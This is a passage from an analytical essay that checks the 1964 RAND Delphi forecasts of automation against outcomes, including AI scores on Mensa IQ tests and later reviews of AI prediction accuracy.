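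In 2003 Pritty Sanghi and David Dowe at Monash University described a short program that scored near the human average on several published IQ tests. It used simple rules for common question types, and they presented it as evidence that a machine could pass an IQ test without being intelligent. By 2017 a model built by Andrew Lovett and Kenneth Forbus had reached about the 75th percentile of American adults on Raven's matrices, a test of diagram puzzles, which is equivalent to an IQ of about 110. No machine could score close to 150 in 1990, or in 2011, the year by which the panel's forecasts implied a 90% chance of one doing so.

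Scores then rose quickly. Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI, gives language models a public IQ test from Mensa Norway. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the test's 35 questions correctly in 2024, more than about nine in ten people do. Lott also wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline so that models could not have seen them in training. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test in April 2025 but only 116 on the offline one.

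In 2026, publicly reported AI scores reached the panel's threshold of an IQ above 150. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gave that model exactly 150, one point too low. In September, *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), reported a score of 151 on a Mensa test, the maximum possible and just over the threshold. If that result counts, the machine arrived after 62 years instead of 26, a delay ratio of 2.4, and about 15 years after the 90% year.

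The best offline score was lower, at 136. *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site ETtoday, reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had achieved this score, making it the first model to exceed 130 on the offline questions. Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable came next with 130. The version of GPT-5.6 that processed images did equally well, which matters because the panel's definition allowed questions with diagrams. The website AI IQ estimates IQ from AI benchmark results instead of giving models an IQ test. It put GPT-5.5 at about 136 in May, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026), but such an estimate cannot establish that a model has passed an actual IQ test.

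The gap between public and offline scores suggests that models may have partly memorized the public questions, and research on other tests makes this plausible. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, and found that rewording the questions lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires about personality and values. The models could largely identify which trait each question measured, and the more advanced ones could choose answers to hit a requested score. Neither paper studied IQ tests, but a published Mensa test is at least as easy to find online as the tests they used.

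Memorization can't explain most of the progress, though, because GPT-5.6's offline score in July 2026 equaled o3's public score from fifteen months earlier. Part of the 20-point gap for o3 may also be unrelated to training data, since the offline questions may be harder or Lott may have converted the raw scores to IQs differently.

A more basic difficulty is that an IQ is a rank among people. Test makers set the average at 100 and choose how many points equal one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Most modern tests use 15 points, and about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on them. The share is about one in 1,100 on the Stanford-Binet test of the 1960s, which used 16 points, and about one in 54 on some of the psychologist Raymond Cattell's tests, which use 24. If TrackingAI uses 15, GPT-5.6's offline score of 136 is 2.4 standard deviations above average, equivalent to about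 158 on Cattell's scale. The panel never named a test, so the same performance can fall below or above 150 depending on which test is used.

Scores this high are also imprecise for people. A sample of 2,000 adults would contain about one person above 150 on the usual scale, so test makers have to extrapolate at the top. Because average performance on IQ tests rose for much of the twentieth century, a model that scores 136 against recent norms would probably score higher against 1964 norms.

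Human norms also depend on the fact that people who do well on one kind of reasoning puzzle tend to do well on others, which lets a short test stand in for a broader ability. This may not be true of machines. Results from ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle benchmarks run by ARC Prize, show how far a model can depart from this pattern. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first benchmark in the series, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the same three. An IQ test built from puzzles like those in the first benchmark would have given the two models almost equal scores.

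## What later reviews of this and similar forecasts found

RAND's 2020 article is the only one of the reviews bearing on the 1964 forecasts that discusses the study itself. It is a few paragraphs long and gives no criteria for judging whether a forecast was correct. RAND listed artificial organs, oral contraception, automated translators and the loss of some jobs to robots as predictions that came true. All of these things have happened, but RAND left out the dates the panels had forecast for them. The loss of "some jobs" is also a much easier prediction to fulfill than the automation panel's forecast, which concerned a quarter of the workforce. Oral contraception was an even easier prediction, since the first pill went on sale in the United States in 1960.

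In other places RAND was too harsh. It counted control of gravity and control of aging as failures, but the science panel's median dates were 2063 for gravity and 2020 at the earliest for aging. RAND also noted that nobody had yet implanted information directly in a human brain, which the panel did not expect until 2600. Of the failures RAND named, only the population forecast had clearly gone wrong by 2020. The population panel expected 8 billion people in 2100, and the world already had 7.8 billion.

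RAND later attributed two of the study's forecasts to single panelists, although Gordon and Helmer had reported dates from the whole panel for both. The first was gravity control, along with the idea of using it to lift enemy troops off the ground. The panel's quartile range for gravity control ran from 2030 to "never", so about half of those who answered gave it an even chance by 2063. Gordon and Helmer added the idea about troops themselves, in a column where they guessed at military uses for the panels' forecasts. The second was the breeding of superintelligent apes and cetaceans for menial work, which RAND credited to "one expert". The item the panel dated described the animals only as "intelligent".

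The correction matters for judging the method because repeated questioning was supposed to weed out bad ideas. Gordon and Helmer were themselves surprised that the panel had not rejected gravity control outright.

### Whether the other panels were as optimistic

The delays in automation relative to the forecasts could mean that people misjudge AI in particular, or that the 1964 experts were too optimistic about technology in general. The other panels' forecasts help distinguish these explanations. In the table below, "or earlier" marks items that Gordon and Helmer included in their description of the world at that date.

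| Forecast | Date forecast | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon and return | 1968 to 1970 | 1969 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| Permanent base on the Moon | 1984 or earlier | not yet | at least 3.1 |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | no power plant yet | at least 2.8 |
| People land on Mars | 2000 or earlier | not yet | at least 1.7 |
| World population of 5.1 billion | 2000 | about 1988 | 0.7 |
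| World population of 8 billion | 2100 | 2022 | 0.4 |

The space panel correctly forecast the Moon landing but was wrong about nearly everything it expected people to do in space afterwards. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the panel agreed remarkably closely about the next fifteen years, and attributed this to the firm timetable of the space programs. NASA had a deadline and the money to meet it. Once the Moon race was over, the American government cut the budget, and the lunar base lost its funding, as machine translation had after 1966. Household robots have a delay ratio of at least 2.6 and self-driving cars have one of 1.6, so the automation panel was no more optimistic than the space panel.

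The panel underestimated population growth. It expected about 2 billion more people between 1963 and 2000, but the actual increase was about 3 billion. Its whole quartile range lay below the curve that Gordon and Helmer drew by extending past growth. Respondents named the acceptance of birth control as one of the main influences on their estimates, and they disagreed about it more than any other. Gordon and Helmer called the forecast "optimistic" and wondered whether the panel would have kept it after another round or two of argument.

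The experts expected desirable machines too early and underestimated how soon unwelcome population growth would come, which looks more like general optimism than a mistake about computers. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on a few items whose outcomes are easy to date, out of 48 for space alone. Population growth also differs from the other items because it is not subject to engineering delays.

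### Collected predictions of human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has published several reviews of predictions of human-level AI, but none scores the 1964 study's forecasts. Its list of expert surveys begins in 1972. The omission is defensible because none of the 1964 panels gave a final date for human-level AI.

AI Impacts worked mainly from a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts cut the original 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey summaries, statements that were not really about general AI, and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years, and it added a few predictions that MIRI had missed. AI Impacts (2015) also assembled a larger database of 1,300 predictions, but 888 of them come from a single informal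 online poll.

Few of the people quoted had stated a probability. AI Impacts therefore read each statement as giving the earliest date by which human-level AI was more likely than not, the latest date by which it was less likely than not, or both. Someone who predicted AI "in about 2045" gave both dates, while someone who said it would not be here by 2080 gave only the second. The medians were 2037 for the first kind of date and 2033 for the second. This method tends to record later dates than people actually expect. For example, someone who expects AI by 2020 but is answering a question about 2060 is recorded under 2060.

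AI Impacts could not check its collection against outcomes, because most of the predictions had not fallen due in 2015, and the median date is still more than ten years away. It could only look for signs of unreliability in the predictions themselves. The 1964 forecasts can now be checked, since all but one of the automation panel's 25 median dates have certainly passed.

*Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) notes that the predictions span about a century, so many of them must be wrong by decades, even if the middle of the distribution turns out to be about right. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for researchers working specifically on general AI and 2051 for other AI researchers, though these groups contained only 13 and 16 people. Surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, presumably because people with exciting views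 are keener to publish them. AI Impacts guessed that choosing optimistic groups makes the median around two decades earlier, and that relying on volunteered statements makes it less than a decade earlier. It had not investigated how accurate experts are in similar fields, so it was relying on judgment when it concluded that AI predictions are less reliable than many kinds of prediction, but perhaps still fairly informative.

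The 1964 study had no protection against the first bias, since people who propose household robots as a topic are probably less doubtful about them than most. It should have suffered less from the second, since Gordon and Helmer asked people for estimates instead of collecting forecasts they had chosen to announce.

### Whether predictions have changed over time

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reported a correlation of only 0.13 between the year a prediction was made and the number of years it gave until AI would arrive. The spread of these waiting times was much the same for predictions made before and after 2000. If decades of research have not changed the forecasts, the forecasts may contain no information about that research.

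AI Impacts considered this less damaging than it sounds, because a sensible forecaster can also predict the same wait year after year. Suppose that human-level AI, if it has not already arrived, has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year. The median wait is then 30 years, and it will still be 30 years a decade later if AI has not arrived. The actual chance may not have been that steady.

The very early statements do stand out. Six from before 1980 all implied waits below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times. But a survey that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published in 1973 suggests that those six people were not typical of the field. Michie had asked 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972 when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50.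 The median answer of 50 years was further off than in all but two of the ten later surveys that AI Impacts compared with it. (The form offered nothing between 20 and 50 years, so the median is rough.)

AI Impacts also disputed an influential earlier use of the same data. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), reported that expert predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and just like past predictions that had already failed. By 2015, errors in the analysis had put the first finding in doubt. AI Impacts showed why the second does not imply that today's predictions will fail too. If people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had split their predictions evenly between waits of 10, 20 and 30 years, and there was still no AI by the end of 2010, every 10-year prediction would have failed, along with two thirds of the 20-year ones and one third of the 30-year ones. Half of the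 failures would be 10-year predictions, though these were only a third of the total. Failed predictions are therefore shorter on average than predictions in general even when people's habits stay the same, so if the two groups look alike, those habits must have changed.

Anyone who judges the 1964 study before all its forecast dates have passed faces the same problem. A reviewer in 1980 could have scored only the items that the panel expected soon.

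### How exaggerated the early optimism was

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973, the period in which the 1964 panel answered its questionnaires. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, read or skimmed several histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their sources. Some were as bold as their reputation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

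Later accounts had exaggerated other forecasts. *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article had other problems, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser also defended Simon's much-quoted 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Simon had added that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as handling rough terrain and dealing with others face to face. This defense is only half convincing, because comparative advantage determines which jobs are worth leaving to people, and people would have one somewhere even if machines could do everything. Simon's addition therefore qualifies his economic forecast but not his technical one.

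Muehlhauser offered these as impressions and did not score any forecasts. He noted that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists and one set of interviews. The 1964 study supports the suspicion that such a sample overstates how optimistic people were at the time, since the automation panel's median date for its IQ machine was twelve years later than Good's date for a far more powerful machine. Like AI Impacts, Muehlhauser treated the 1972 survey as the earliest of its kind, so his account did not include this evidence.

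### Technology forecasts that have fallen due

The closest thing to a proper scoring of 1960s forecasts covers a list from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist, and Anthony Wiener, rather than the RAND study's own forecasts. The list contained 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight judges with scientific and industrial experience rate each forecast independently, from 1 for a remarkable success to 5 for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better. About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016).

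Forecasts about computing did well. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and the many uses of lasers. Two of the four lowest-rated forecasts were about human hibernation. The computing result agrees with the automation panel's success in forecasting bank links and legal searches, but business use of computers was already growing fast in 1967, and the forecast was very broad.

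Whether 45% is a good result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. It would be close to ideal for a list of median dates, like those of 1964, but Kahn and Wiener had claimed much more confidence. They gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser reasoned that they must have put each of the first 100 innovations above that. On this reading they were badly overconfident, and asking a panel for separate 50% and 90% years was at least a better method.

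Albright's scoring also has weaknesses. The judges differed widely in how many forecasts they accepted as correct, and they agreed least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. No other experts rated the same list in 1967, so there is no way to tell how many of the successes were obvious at the time.

A Delphi forecast from 1969 did worse. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes a review that asked the original contributors to judge their predictions in hindsight. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. Their disillusionment may have biased their judgment, but they had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

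Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts drawn from experts nevertheless had the highest number of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye et al. concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

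The automation panel was better at naming inventions than at predicting when they would be used. Judging forecasts by whether the inventions eventually appear is rather generous, however, because a forecast with no deadline can never be proved wrong, and experts who name only plausible inventions will build up a good score over time.

Two of the other findings fit the 1964 record less well. Fye et al. found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, but the automation panel's dates were nearly always too early if judged by widespread use. They also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain this from their data. The 1964 robot forecasts do not support that result. Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring, since Fye et al. had to interpret many forecasts, especially those in government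 documents, before they could measure them.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow

Since 2025, forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress instead of overestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

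Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and had been more bullish than most, also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

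Todd attributed the slow forecasts partly to doubt about whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, and partly to misreading growth curves. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects only two more points after the first step will soon be predicting scores that are too low.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including several of Todd's own, and the period was one of unusually fast progress, so this was not a neutral audit. Forecasts for 2025 alone looked more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 percentage points too low.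 These forecasters were fairly accurate, but when they missed by a wide margin, they too underestimated progress.

The reversal partly reflects a change in what people forecast. Most of the 1964 items depended on buyers, laws and factories, none of which are needed for a benchmark score a year or two ahead. This doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the IQ machine was also defined by a test score and came 36 years late. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and so far they have been right. The 1964 automation panel made its worst near-term mistake on employment.
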